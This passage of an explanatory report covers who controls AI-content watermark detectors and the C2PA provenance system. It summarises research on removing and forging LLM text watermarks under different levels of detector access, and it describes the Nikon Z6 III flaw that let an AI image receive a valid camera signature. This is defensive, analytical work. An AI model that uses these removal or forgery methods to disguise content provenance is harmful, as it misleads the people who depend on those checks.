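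Vetting users can be inequitable. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) separates equity from access to a detector and its usefulness. Equity here means that people everywhere get both the tools and the capacity to use them. Google's early requirement of a work email address would do badly on equity.

Gowal and colleagues at Google want attacks to be computationally infeasible at scale for people who can only query the detector. They consider this more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the model.

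### What attackers gain from a detector

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk for text. Most of the team works at Meta, which has its own text watermark, TextSeal. They watermarked 1,000 answers from a freely downloadable model, averaging 360 tokens, and set the detector to wrongly flag about one unmarked text in a thousand. To test forgery, they used 1,000 answers written by people, averaging 220 tokens. They counted an attack as successful if it flipped the detector's verdict.

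The experiments compared four levels of access to the detector. At the first, the attacker has no access. At the second, the detector answers only yes or no. At the third, it also gives the p-value of the text, and at the fourth, a fully transparent detector gives a score for every token. The watermarks were Gumbel-max, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced in 2022, and KGW, each with one key and with two. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across these four versions, for attacks that rewrote the whole text and attacks that changed about a tenth of it.

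| What the attacker gets | Removal, whole text rewritten | Removal, a tenth changed | Forgery, whole text rewritten | Forgery, a tenth changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4–95.2% | 1.5–34.4% | 0.0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81.4–98.9% | 1.6–40.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 15.9–98.7% | 6.2–78.6% | 1.3–56.3% |

Attackers without a detector usually removed the watermark if they rewrote the whole text. Getting yes-or-no answers from a detector raised their success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points and let them change the text slightly less. Keeping a text detector closed therefore does little to stop people willing to rewrite everything, but it does more against those who want to keep most of the wording. Against the single-key version of Gumbel-max, light edits removed the watermark in 1.5 percent of cases without a detector, 1.6 percent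 with yes-or-no answers and 72.2 percent with token scores.

The detector's level of transparency mattered much more for forgery. When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, forgery succeeded at most 1.1 percent of the time, which Milis and colleagues regard as chance. Full transparency raised the success rate to 78.6 percent on the single-key version of KGW, and they conclude that this rules out releasing a fully transparent detector.

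A detector that returns a p-value behaved much like a transparent one, although an attacker needed at least twice as many queries. A signed receipt showing the p-value would help someone contest a verdict, but if every user got one, attackers would too. A safer receipt would record only the verdict and the detector's version, and an examiner could recompute the p-value later.

The results leave advocates of openness with an awkward choice between leaving the owner in control and making forgery practical. Public access to a hosted detector that returns only yes or no is nearly harmless, but the owner can still refuse users, change the threshold or give a false answer. Publishing the detector takes those powers away, but anyone who runs it can then read the token scores and use them to forge the watermark.

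The study covers only text. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and an attacker can alter all of them slightly without spoiling the picture. Even a yes-or-no answer from a detector may therefore be more useful for attacking an image watermark than a text watermark. Milis and colleagues give no reason to think that Google's daily limits on image checks are unnecessary.

### Publishing half of the key

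Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that publishes part of a text detector and uses the rest to catch people who abuse it. The idea of publishing part of a key dates back to 1997 work on video watermarks.

The company starts with two independent keys. Before each token, the software picks one of them with equal probability, and that key influences the choice of token. Each key therefore contributes about half of the watermark, spread evenly through the text. The company publishes a detector with one key, which anyone can use to find only that half of the mark, and keeps the other key secret. The company's private detector combines the evidence from both halves and gives the final verdict.

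Attackers who use the public detector can see only the public half, so that is the half they change most. This leaves a trace, because the two halves should be about equally strong in a text that nobody has tampered with. The private detector measures the difference between them:

$$T = S_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{priv}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(s_{\text{pub},t} - s_{\text{priv},t}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{pub},t}$ and $s_{\text{priv},t}$ are the scores of token $t$ under the public and private keys, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Forging the watermark tends to make $T$ positive, and removing it tends to make $T$ negative.

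Chance alone will also make $T$ differ from zero, so the detector needs to know how large a difference is suspicious. In an honest text the two keys are interchangeable. Swapping their labels at any token reverses the sign of that token's difference, and the result is just as plausible as the original. The software therefore reverses the signs at random 50,000 times and recalculates $T$ each time. For forgery, the p-value is

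$$p_{\text{forgery}} = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T^{(r)} \ge T\}}{1 + R}$$

where $R$ is the number of random versions and $T^{(r)}$ is the value of $T$ in version $r$. If the p-value is below 0.001, the imbalance is too large to be a plausible accident.

The private detector looks for a watermark first. If it finds one, it tests whether the public half is suspiciously strong, which would suggest forgery. If it finds none, it tests whether the public half is suspiciously weak, which would suggest removal. An unmarked text can therefore trigger a false alarm in two ways, which raises the risk from about one in a thousand to about two in a thousand.

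In one example from the study, the attack made both the public and the private detector find a watermark in a human answer about flat taxes, but the imbalance test flagged the forgery with a p-value of 0.00024. Both detectors also found a watermark in an attacked human answer about the video game *No Man's Sky*, but its imbalance p-value was 0.0077, too high for the test to flag. The company would have accepted that answer as its own model's work.

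In one of the stronger forgery tests, 993 of 1,000 texts fooled the public detector and 849 also fooled the private one. The imbalance test caught all but 188 of these. When Milis and colleagues tried an attacker who adapted to the imbalance test, 447 texts got through. They describe the remaining risk as real but bounded. That is fair for an attacker who doesn't adapt, but a company would find it hard to dismiss the 447 texts that got through when the attacker did.

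The imbalance test is much less effective against removal. Blind rewriting weakens both halves equally, leaving no imbalance to detect, and about 81 percent of these attempts still succeeded. The same was true of attackers who received only yes-or-no answers. Milis and colleagues also built split versions of KGW and SynthID-Text, and the test caught many of the attacks on those too.

The public detector is weaker than the company's private one. It missed 9.0 percent of unaltered watermarked texts, while the private one missed 1.7 percent. The gap is wider for short texts. On the first 100 tokens, the public detector found the watermark in 24.6 percent of texts and the private one in 57.7 percent.

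Even so, if companies published half of their keys, a teacher could run one program that held every participating company's public key instead of visiting each company's site. A company also could not hide its link to an embarrassing text by staying silent, because anyone could check for the public half of its watermark. Meta may be unusually well placed to try this, since TextSeal already alternates between two keys.

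The company would still give the final verdict. If the public detector found Meta's mark in a defamatory article, Meta could reply that its private test showed a forgery, and nobody without the private key could check. The test wrongly labelled about 0.17 percent of 5,992 genuine marked texts as forgeries, so an honest company would rarely disown its own output by accident, but a dishonest one could misreport the result. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to platforms, regulators, investigators and plagiarism checkers. Licensing it to even one independent examiner would make a false claim of forgery much riskier.

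### Marks that anyone can check and only the company can write

Content Credentials already use digital signatures, which a company makes with a secret key and anyone can verify with the matching public key. Several groups of cryptographers have tried to hide such a signature inside the content, where it is harder to lose.

*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. In a scheme with only public detection, anyone can look for the mark, but the information they use to find it may also let them create it. Public verifiability means outsiders can check the mark without being able to create it. They also need to know which public key belongs to which company, for which *DHMark* relies on a registry.

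*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents the first publicly detectable scheme for text. The model writes an opening passage, and the company signs a digest of it with a secret key. The software hides the signature's bits in the text that follows by drawing candidate continuations until one encodes the right bits. A reader's software recomputes the digest, extracts the bits and checks the signature with the public key. The detector contains no secret, so publishing it does not help a forger.

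The main cost is length. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the scheme's guarantee as a formula: a reader can detect the mark if an unbroken stretch of about

$$2\ell\,(1 + \ell_{\text{sig}})$$

tokens survives, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in a block and $\ell_{\text{sig}}$ is the length of the signature in bits. Each copy of the mark needs one block for the signed passage and one for every bit of the signature, and the factor of two ensures that any stretch of that length contains a complete copy. With four-token blocks and a 384-bit signature, the guarantee would require 3,080 tokens, or several pages. The formula is a worst case, and the released version manages with about 1,000 tokens, but that is still far longer than most emails.

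The scheme also needs unpredictable text. Its proofs assume that each block could be written in a huge number of ways, so that the software can find a natural continuation with the right bits. This is often untrue of code and arithmetic. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the scheme with a small model, whose score fell from 81.1 to 1.4 percent on school maths problems and from 54.9 percent to zero on programming problems. The detector recognised 97.4 percent of marked 1,000-token texts, but replacing some words with synonyms destroyed the signature. Luan and colleagues were comparing the scheme with one of their own, and the losses might be smaller with a larger model or a better implementation. But a company seems unlikely to accept losses close to these.

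Newer theoretical work tries to make such signatures tolerate editing. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) combines a digital signature with an error-correcting code whose output looks random. The company can publish everything needed to read and write the code and keep only the signing key secret, so an outsider could encode a message but not sign it validly. The construction assumes an idealised model that picks every token with equal probability, which no useful language model does. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also covers a version where attackers hold the verification key. Its definition of forgery allows for people who copy part of a model's output approximately and add text around it.

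Images have more room for a signature, but an ordinary signature fails if a single bit of the file changes, and an image watermark has to survive cropping and compression. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) worked out how to combine a signature with a watermark that survives such edits. Most of the team was at Google DeepMind, including Sven Gowal, who leads the research on SynthID for images.

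The scheme first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that stays almost the same after common edits. The company signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture with an ordinary robust watermark. To check a picture, anyone can extract them, verify the signature with the public key, compute a fresh embedding from the picture and compare it with the signed one. The mark counts only if the signature is valid and the embeddings match. If someone moved the mark to another picture, the embeddings would not match.

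The team proved that this works if the signature, the robust watermark and the embedding are all secure. The embedding is the weak part. The two best embedding models they tested reliably told copies from unrelated pictures, with AUROC scores of 0.990 and 0.986. But an attack that changed the pixel values only slightly cut the second model's score to 0.057, which means it got nearly every comparison the wrong way round. An attacker could therefore make an innocent picture match a signed embedding. Apple had a similar problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, a comparable model it put on customers' devices as part of a system for detecting child abuse images. Researchers soon found ways to make unrelated pictures match.

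The signature is also large. The shortest standard option in the paper takes 384 bits, while the version of SynthID that Google offers partners carries 136. A company could store the signature in a database and hide only a reference in the picture, but then whoever ran the database could stop people from checking. Fairoze and colleagues expect engineers to solve the space problem and consider the embedding the main obstacle. They found that more accurate embedding models resisted attack somewhat better, so models released since their February 2025 results may do better still. Even a perfect version would only prevent forgery, because they know of no image watermark that resists removal by someone who has the full detector.

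### A detector that never sees the text

VOW, the protocol that Luan and colleagues propose, keeps the detector hosted but makes it very hard for the host to cheat. It also protects the user's privacy, so a hospital or law firm could check its confidential documents for an AI company's mark without showing them to that company.

Before using the watermark, the company publishes a signed record containing a public key, the statistical test, the threshold and a description of the outputs it promises to mark. VOW's watermark is a variant of KGW in which the secret key and the two previous tokens determine which tokens the model favours. These tokens are called "green" and the rest "red". To check a text, the user's software needs to know which of the text's tokens are green, and only the company can work that out.

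The software asks about each token in disguise. It converts the token and the two before it, together called $x$, into an element $H(x)$ of a mathematical group where raising to a power is easy but reversing it without knowing the power is infeasible. It then picks a random number $r$ and sends $H(x)^r$, which looks random to the company. The company raises this to the power of its secret key $k$ and sends it back, and the software removes the disguise:

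$$\left(\left(H(x)^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r} = H(x)^{k}$$

A further calculation on the result shows whether the token is green. The company also sends a proof that it used the secret key matching its published public key. The proof does not reveal the secret key, and the software rejects the answer if the proof fails.

The user's software then counts the green tokens and does the statistics itself. In unmarked text each distinct token and context has an even chance of being green, so with $n$ of them and $g$ green, the p-value is

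$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(n, 0.5) \ge g\right]$$

Luan and colleagues set the threshold at one false alarm in 100,000, so a text with 200 such items would need at least 131 green ones to be flagged. The detector found 99.4 percent of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. Checking 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds of computing. The exchange sends about 13.5 times as much data as the text, or roughly 40 kilobytes for a 3,000-character page, which an ordinary internet connection handles easily.

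This design prevents several abuses that are possible with an ordinary hosted detector. The company can't return a false "not detected" for an embarrassing text, because it doesn't know which text it is checking. It also can't secretly raise the threshold, because the threshold is published and the user applies it. The user can save the exchange and later show it, with the text, to a court or a journalist, who can confirm the result without the company's help. The saved VOW exchange proves that the result follows from the published key and rules, while a signed verdict would prove only that the company gave that answer.

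The company can still refuse to answer, and it can see who is asking, when, and how many tokens they want to check. The published record also doesn't show that the company marks everything it promised to mark. A user could test a document against several of the company's records and mention only the one that gave the desired result, so an organisation has to settle in advance which record applies.

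A more serious weakness is that VOW tells the user whether each token is green, which is close to full transparency. When Luan and colleagues used these answers to build texts without the key, all 1,000 texts passed an honest check. A company that sees plaintext could watch for users who submit suspiciously similar texts, but VOW hides the plaintext. The company could limit queries, but that would also limit honest users.

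VOW does no better than its rivals at detecting paraphrased text. After another language model had paraphrased the marked texts, the detector found fewer than one in ten, even with a threshold loosened to allow one false alarm in a hundred. Marking also lowered the small test model's share of correct answers from 81.1 to 78.0 percent on maths and from 54.9 to 50.0 percent on programming. VOW works only with green and red lists, so SynthID-Text would need a different protocol, and one for the neural network that reads SynthID's image marks would probably be even harder to build.

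### Lending out part of a detector

A company may want to give a regulator or a university more access to its detector than a public website offers, but not the whole detector. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes keys that detect marks only in content of a permitted kind. In one example, each senior reviewer at a scientific conference gets a key for papers in one subject.

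The model first drafts an answer, and a classifier labels its topic. The software uses a master key to derive a watermark key for that topic, then generates the answer again with the watermark in it. The company gives each outside checker a restricted key that can derive watermark keys only for permitted topics. To check a text, the detector classifies it, derives the topic's key and looks for the watermark. If the topic isn't permitted, the restricted key can't derive the watermark key, and watermarked text should look just like unmarked text to the checker.

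In this scheme, the company stores one master key, and each checker holds one compact restricted key. Giving out a separate key for each kind of content would be impractical, because 50 yes-or-no labels have $2^{50}$ combinations, more than a quadrillion.

The prototype is far from ready. Huang and colleagues tested five topics, with about 50 texts for each. Keys detected 86 to 98 percent of the marked texts on their own topic, but also 14 to 33 percent of those on other topics. The key for medicine, for instance, flagged a third of the texts about sports. Huang and colleagues attribute this to false alarms in their error-correcting code, which a better implementation might reduce. Until then, a flag from one of these keys is poor evidence that a text is on that key's topic. The mark also increased the time to generate 400 tokens from 5.6 to 10.5 seconds, and checking them took another 4.6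 seconds.

A restricted key would limit the damage from a leak, since a thief could learn nothing about other topics. The legitimate holder could still misuse it on a permitted topic, and could probably forge marks on that topic too, because in this construction the topic's key can both write and read the mark. The restriction also has to depend on something the detector can determine from the text alone. A company could limit a police force to texts about fraud, but limiting the force to one suspect or one month would be much harder.

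### How the options compare

The table compares these proposals with the two arrangements companies already use. Anyone with a copy of the encoder or the secret keys can forge a mark, not only the parties the table lists.

| Arrangement | Who can check | Who can forge | What the owner still controls | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted detector with yes-or-no answers | Anyone the owner allows | The owner; outsiders almost never in the text tests | Access, threshold and every verdict | Yes, including Google's portal |
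| Fully published detector | Anyone | The owner; outsiders in up to 79% of attempts in the text tests | Which outputs to mark | Yes, for some image watermarks |
| Split key for text | Anyone for the public half; the owner and licensees for the final verdict | The owner; outsiders in 19% to 45% of attempts in two of the stronger tests | The private key, the final verdict and the licences | No |
| Signature hidden in text | Anyone | Only the holder of the signing key | The signing key and which outputs to mark | No |
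| Signature hidden in an image | Anyone | The holder of the signing key; for now, also outsiders who can fool the embedding | The signing key, and any database the scheme needs | No |
| VOW | Anyone the service answers; later, anyone with the text and the record | The owner; outsiders who can make enough queries | Whether to answer, and the published rules | No |
| Attribute-based keys | Holders of restricted keys, for their topics; the owner for everything | The owner; probably key holders, for their topics | The master key, the topics and who gets a key | No |

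Combining the split key with another of these ideas could address its main problem, which is that nobody can check the company's claim that a mark is forged. PVMark, another research system that *DHMark* describes, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that it ran a secret detector correctly without revealing the key. With such proofs, the company could publish half of the key and still have to prove any claim of forgery. Milis and colleagues did not test that combination. A company that answered every request for a proof would in effect be running another yes-or-no detector, which their results suggest is a fairly small risk for text.

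## How the C2PA consortium decides whose signatures count

Anyone can check Content Credentials, the signed notes about a file's origin, on their own computer, because the checking software is open source. But the software fully trusts a signature only if it recognises the organisation that vouched for the signer. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium, keeps the official list of these organisations. Its members therefore have much more control over whose signatures pass than over who can check a file.

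### What the checking software looks for

C2PA calls the signed note a manifest. It contains statements about the file, such as "a camera captured this" or "an AI model generated this". The tool that made or edited the file signs these statements with a secret key.

The checking software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. It verifies the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate, a digital document that ties the key to a particular product. It then traces the certificate back to the company that issued it and looks for that issuer on C2PA's trust list. C2PA requires every checking tool to recognise this list, but customised tools may add other issuers.

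This process has no hidden score or threshold, and nobody has to upload a confidential file. Two people who use the same software and the same list should get the same answer.

In *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, Shanley (2026), writing for the certificate issuer DigiCert, explains that the certificate identifies the application or service that signed. It gives little information about the person using that tool. A separate group has designed an optional second signature for publishers and photographers who want to put their own names to their work.

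A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statements since the tool signed them, but the statements may still be false. If a tool lets its users describe an AI picture as an ordinary photo, the signature on that description will still be valid. C2PA's main protection against this is to control which tools can get a trusted certificate.

### Who sits on the steering committee

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA's *News* page, Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May 2024 and TikTok in July 2026. The table combines the current list on C2PA's *Membership* page with the fees in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), which contains C2PA's charter.

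| Level | How to join | Annual fee | Role | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $35,000 | Governs C2PA and approves its specifications | Adobe, Amazon, BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok, Truepic |
| General | By application | $5,000 | Votes in working groups | 37 organisations, including Nikon, ElevenLabs, the Associated Press and the rights group WITNESS |
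| Contributor | Open to all | None | Joins designated working groups but takes no part in formal supermajority votes | Several hundred, including the EBU, the New York Times and X |

Steering and general members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which hosts the project. The steering fee has risen from the $27,000 that C2PA (2025) quoted in an introductory slide deck, but a company like Google could easily afford either amount. The invitation requirement keeps out more organisations than the fee does.

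The committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs votes from at least 75 percent of the active members. With all eleven active, that means nine votes, so any three members can block it. Google and OpenAI together would need one more member to block a proposal and seven more to pass it. Google therefore has far less power over the trust list than over SynthID, whose detector it can change on its own.

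Most of the members make AI tools that generate media, and the BBC is the only news organisation among them. So a rule that suited large software companies and inconvenienced small newsrooms could pass without much resistance.

Under the charter, outsiders can do little to challenge such a rule. Only steering members can appeal, within 30 days and only over procedural errors, and the committee's chair decides the appeal. An earlier charter from the Joint Development Foundation did not limit appeals to procedural errors. Members also need approval to disclose non-public information from meetings, so WITNESS could disagree with a proposal in a working group and still not be free to publish the details.

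Apple attaches Content Credentials to AI images but is not on C2PA's membership list. Anyone can implement the standard without joining, but Apple has no vote on the rules.

### How a tool gets permission to sign

C2PA launched its conformance programme in June 2025 to decide which products and certificate issuers to approve. The steering committee governs the programme, and a task force administers it. *Raising the bar for trust*, an article by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an allied group that promotes the standard, compares the programme with the certification programmes behind the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi labels.

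The maker of a camera, editing program or AI image generator fills out an expression of interest and signs a legal agreement with C2PA. It then submits documents showing how the product creates manifests, where it stores its secret keys and how it prevents misuse. C2PA adds approved products to a public list and sends their makers a conformance letter. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate issuer SSL, the maker takes that letter to a listed issuer, which checks the company and the product again before supplying a certificate. Listed issuers may give these certificates only to approved products.

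C2PA controls who can issue a trusted certificate and who can receive one, because issuers must meet its certificate policy to get on the trust list. It also controls the "CR" icon, which shows the public that a file has Content Credentials. Products that fail the programme may not use the icon.

Each certificate records one of two current assurance levels, which indicate how well the product protects its signing process. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that Google's Pixel Camera app had reached the higher level, which at that time was possible for mobile apps only on Google's Android operating system. There may be a good technical reason for this, since the higher level requires hardware-backed key storage and fresh evidence that the device is secure, but Google was helping to govern a programme whose higher level no iPhone app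 could reach.

When the programme began, applicants declared that they met the requirements and C2PA's staff reviewed their documents, with no independent inspections. In May 2025 the programme's administrator, Scott Perry, said that C2PA lacked the mechanisms to hold companies accountable for meeting the specification, according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary that Perry checked. In *C2PA & CAWG*, Perry and Scouten (2025) tentatively scheduled independent assessments and four assurance levels for the second quarter of 2026.

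Certificate issuers set their own prices. SSL offers one lower-level certificate free for a year, with 10,000 trusted timestamps. In July 2025, C2PA was considering an application fee and a charge for listing products, according to the machine-written minutes in Trust over IP's *2025-07-09 GATF Meeting Notes* (2025). For a small developer, the larger burden is probably the time it takes to prepare the security documents and keep up with changes to the specification.

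### What happened to the earlier signatures

Before the official list was ready, C2PA's Verify website used an interim trust list. Until the end of 2025, a company could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask for it to be added. A C2PA white paper (2025) called the interim list "internally maintained & unofficial".

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it can still sign files until they expire, and C2PA promises that a file signed while its certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older trust model. However, according to C2PA's *FAQs* page, other checking tools can choose whether to respect the interim list. An unaltered photo signed in 2024 could therefore show as trusted on C2PA's own site and as coming from an unknown signer on another.

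Shanley warns that future tools may not recognise files signed outside the official framework. DigiCert has a reason to stress this risk because it sells signing services that fit the framework, but C2PA's rules do allow this outcome. The consequences are milder than when Google stops looking for an old watermark, because C2PA announced the change months ahead and a newsroom that still trusts the old certificates can configure its own software to accept them.

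Several parties can stop a signature from counting:

| Who acts | What they can withdraw | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate issuer | A certificate | Tools that check for revocation may reject files signed with it |
| C2PA | A product's entry on the conforming list | The maker can't get new trusted certificates for it |
| C2PA | An issuer's entry on the trust list | Certificates from that issuer no longer trace back to the list |
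| Operator of a checking tool | Support for the interim list or another extra list | Files signed under that list appear untrusted in that tool |

Removing an issuer is the most drastic of these steps, because it would hurt every company that had bought certificates from it. C2PA's agreements with issuers and product makers include mediation and dispute resolution, but a photographer whose camera maker lost its certificate would not be a party to those agreements.

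### Nikon's revoked certificates

In 2025 Nikon disowned photos it had already certified. On 27 August it had released new software for its Z6 III camera, the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service. The service let the camera sign photos under the C2PA standard and was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who needed their work to be trusted.

Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines several frames into one image. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended its Authenticity Service. Nikon Rumors published the notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

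Horshack later showed that the flaw could also get an AI-generated image signed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he generated a picture of a pug flying a plane and encoded it in Nikon's raw file format, with the help of a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate. He then used the multiple exposure mode to have the camera sign it. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, and it passed validation as a signed photo without Horshack having to steal a key or break any cryptography.

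The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect those already on cameras. Nikon then emailed registered users that it would revoke them, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the revocation covered every certificate issued to date. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* explains that a software fix alone would have left the images signed through the flaw valid.

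The revocation also affected honest photographers. A certificate does not record whether the camera signed a real scene or a fabricated one, such as a pug in a cockpit, so withdrawing it removes the support for both. A photojournalist who had signed genuine pictures in the first week of September could no longer rely on those signatures.

Some signatures may still count after a revocation if they have a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service certifies when the signature existed. C2PA uses the timestamp to work out whether the signature came before the revocation. A tool that accepted all earlier signatures would also accept any fakes that Horshack's method had produced by then, while a tool that rejected them all would reject genuine photos too. Without a trusted timestamp, a photo's owner can't prove that the signature is older than the revocation, so the photographer would need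 evidence other than the signature.

Revocation also works only if checking tools look for it. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Horshack showed that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. At that point, a fake could pass on one site while a genuine photo failed on another.

Nikon had a strong reason to revoke the certificates. It emailed everyone with a registered camera, and outsiders could see and criticise the decision. But public revocation can also be used to punish someone. Nikon's users installed certificates on their own cameras, and if each certificate is unique, a maker under government pressure could revoke a single unwelcome photographer's certificate.

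### How a watermark can recover lost metadata

Many photos never reach this test because they have already lost their manifests. C2PA's remedy is to hide a watermark in the image that can be used to find a stored copy of the manifest. A fingerprint of the image can also be used to find it. C2PA calls both methods soft bindings because they survive changes that would break the exact hash.

When a picture has no metadata, a checking tool can look for a watermark and read the identifier in it. The tool sends that identifier to a lookup service, which returns the stored manifest. The tool can then verify the manifest's signature against the trust list as usual. According to *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, C2PA added a standard interface for these lookups in version 2.2 of its specification.

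C2PA also publishes a list of approved algorithms for soft bindings. The list helps tools agree on which methods to support, but a tool still needs a detector for each watermark. Anyone can run the detector Adobe has released for its TrustMark watermark, but the owner of a proprietary watermark can require people to buy a licence or send it their files. If Google's SynthID carried the identifier, Google would decide which tools could begin the lookup, even though every later step was open.

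Whoever runs the database also influences which signatures can be checked. If a company deleted a manifest or shut down its lookup service, the watermark would no longer lead to the manifest. Anyone with a saved copy could still verify its signature, so it would help if several organisations kept copies.

A watermark can also lead to the wrong manifest, for instance because an attacker copied it from another picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) sets out dozens of combinations in which a file's attached manifest, watermark and fingerprint agree or disagree. These are five of them:

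| Attached manifest | Manifest found through watermark | Manifest found through fingerprint | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the file | Matches | Matches | Media validates | High |
| Matches the file | Missing from the registry | Matches | Media validates | High |
| Doesn't match | Matches | Matches | Match, after someone replaced the attached manifest | High |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Matches | Possible match | Low |
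| Doesn't match | No watermark found | Doesn't match | Media modified | Lowest |

The third row is the best argument for combining the methods, because the watermark leads back to the right manifest even though an attacker has swapped it. In the last row, the tool can't tell an attack from ordinary heavy editing, and the confidence rating reflects this.

### When a signature contradicts a watermark

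Even when the combinations of signals above lead to a manifest that fits the file, the manifest can leave out something that an AI company's watermark reveals. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy this is to arrange.

Researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely downloadable image model, and marked them with Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They then made two signed versions of each picture. One version's manifest truthfully recorded that an AI model had created the picture. The other's recorded that a photo editor had edited it and omitted the field that discloses an AI source, which C2PA's specification allows. Both versions had valid signatures and kept the watermark.

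The researchers uploaded an example to the Content Credentials Verify website. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the truthful manifest, but with the other manifest it presented the picture as edited and did not mention AI, because it reads only the manifest. It also warned that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, since the researchers had signed the pictures with a certificate they had made themselves.

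The trust list worked in the experiment, since the warning would have given a careful user a reason for doubt. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from an approved product would remove the warning. This is very likely true, but an attacker would need an approved product that signed the edit without recording where the picture came from. The team describes how someone might do this by lightly editing a marked picture in Photoshop. They did not test this method, and wrote the misleading manifest themselves. That manifest leaves the picture's origin blank, and a viewer is likely to assume that a human made it.

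They propose a simple test that reads both signals and reports a contradiction if the watermark indicates AI and the manifest doesn't. It sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with the misleading manifest, of which 1,500 had first been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The watermark was easy to read in all of them, with at least 90 percent of its bits intact. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because once both signals are clear, the test only has to compare them. They found no false alarms, but they checked only 500 unmarked pictures, so the real false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, far too high for a platform handling millions of photos. They also didn't test genuine camera photos with valid manifests, where a false alarm would do the most harm.

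Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require editing programs to look for existing watermarks before signing. This would catch the problem before a file is signed, but it would again raise the question of who controls the detector. To look for SynthID, every camera app and photo editor would need access to Google's detector. A false alarm from that detector could also stop an honest photographer from getting a clean signature. C2PA could limit the requirement to watermarks with published detectors, but the check would miss SynthID, which Google, OpenAI and Apple use.

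OpenAI's site checks both signals, so a user could notice when they contradict each other in OpenAI's own images, but would still have to decide which one to believe. In the case the researchers built, the watermark is probably the better evidence, because removing a statement from a manifest is easier than forging a robust watermark. But if someone with a SynthID encoder marked a genuine press photo, the camera's signature would be the better evidence.

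### Objections to the trust list

In *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, warn that people may distrust files without credentials, whatever C2PA intends. They also note that C2PA's own study of possible harms recognises a risk to privacy and a risk of enforced suppression of speech. Someone filming police violence on an old phone has no way to sign the video, and might not want a device to record where and when they were filming.

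C2PA replies that the core standard does not attribute content to individuals or organisations, to protect privacy as far as possible. It says extensions that name people are for groups that understand the risks. This answers the worry about forced identification fairly well, as long as platforms don't make the extensions compulsory. The reply is less help to the person with the old phone, because C2PA cannot control how viewers interpret a missing signature.

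Small publishers can get basic Content Credentials by using an approved product, and C2PA charges no licence fee for the standard, but their files will then carry the product's name in the certificate. Identifying the newsroom that published a photo requires another signature and another list, such as the list of verified news publishers kept by IPTC, a standards body for the news media. IPTC rejects certificates held by a vendor that signs for several organisations, because listing one would verify all of the vendor's customers at once. The rule is sound, but it means that a local paper has to get and maintain its own certificate instead of renting a shared signing service.

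Security researchers object that C2PA promises too much. Nemecek and colleagues cite Neal Krawetz, who in 2024 described how an attacker could strip a manifest and attach a new one with different statements. C2PA maintains in its FAQ that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which it calls infeasible. That is true of forging a signature without the key, but a real camera signed Horshack's pug image with a real key.

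C2PA's better reply is the conformance programme. The programme's list of threats includes misuse of a signing tool and tampering with a file as it is created, which is close to what Horshack did. But an applicant that declares its own product secure can report only the weaknesses it knows about. Independent assessors would be more likely to find a flaw like Nikon's before photographers relied on the camera, particularly if C2PA let them attack the product as well as read its documents.

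## What happened when earlier industries standardised on one company's watermark

C2PA's members can share control of a trust list because none of them owns it. Control of a watermark is harder to share because one company usually owns the technology and the others have to license it. Film studios, music companies, broadcasters and electronics makers faced this problem years before AI companies did.

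### Cinavia and the Blu-ray licence

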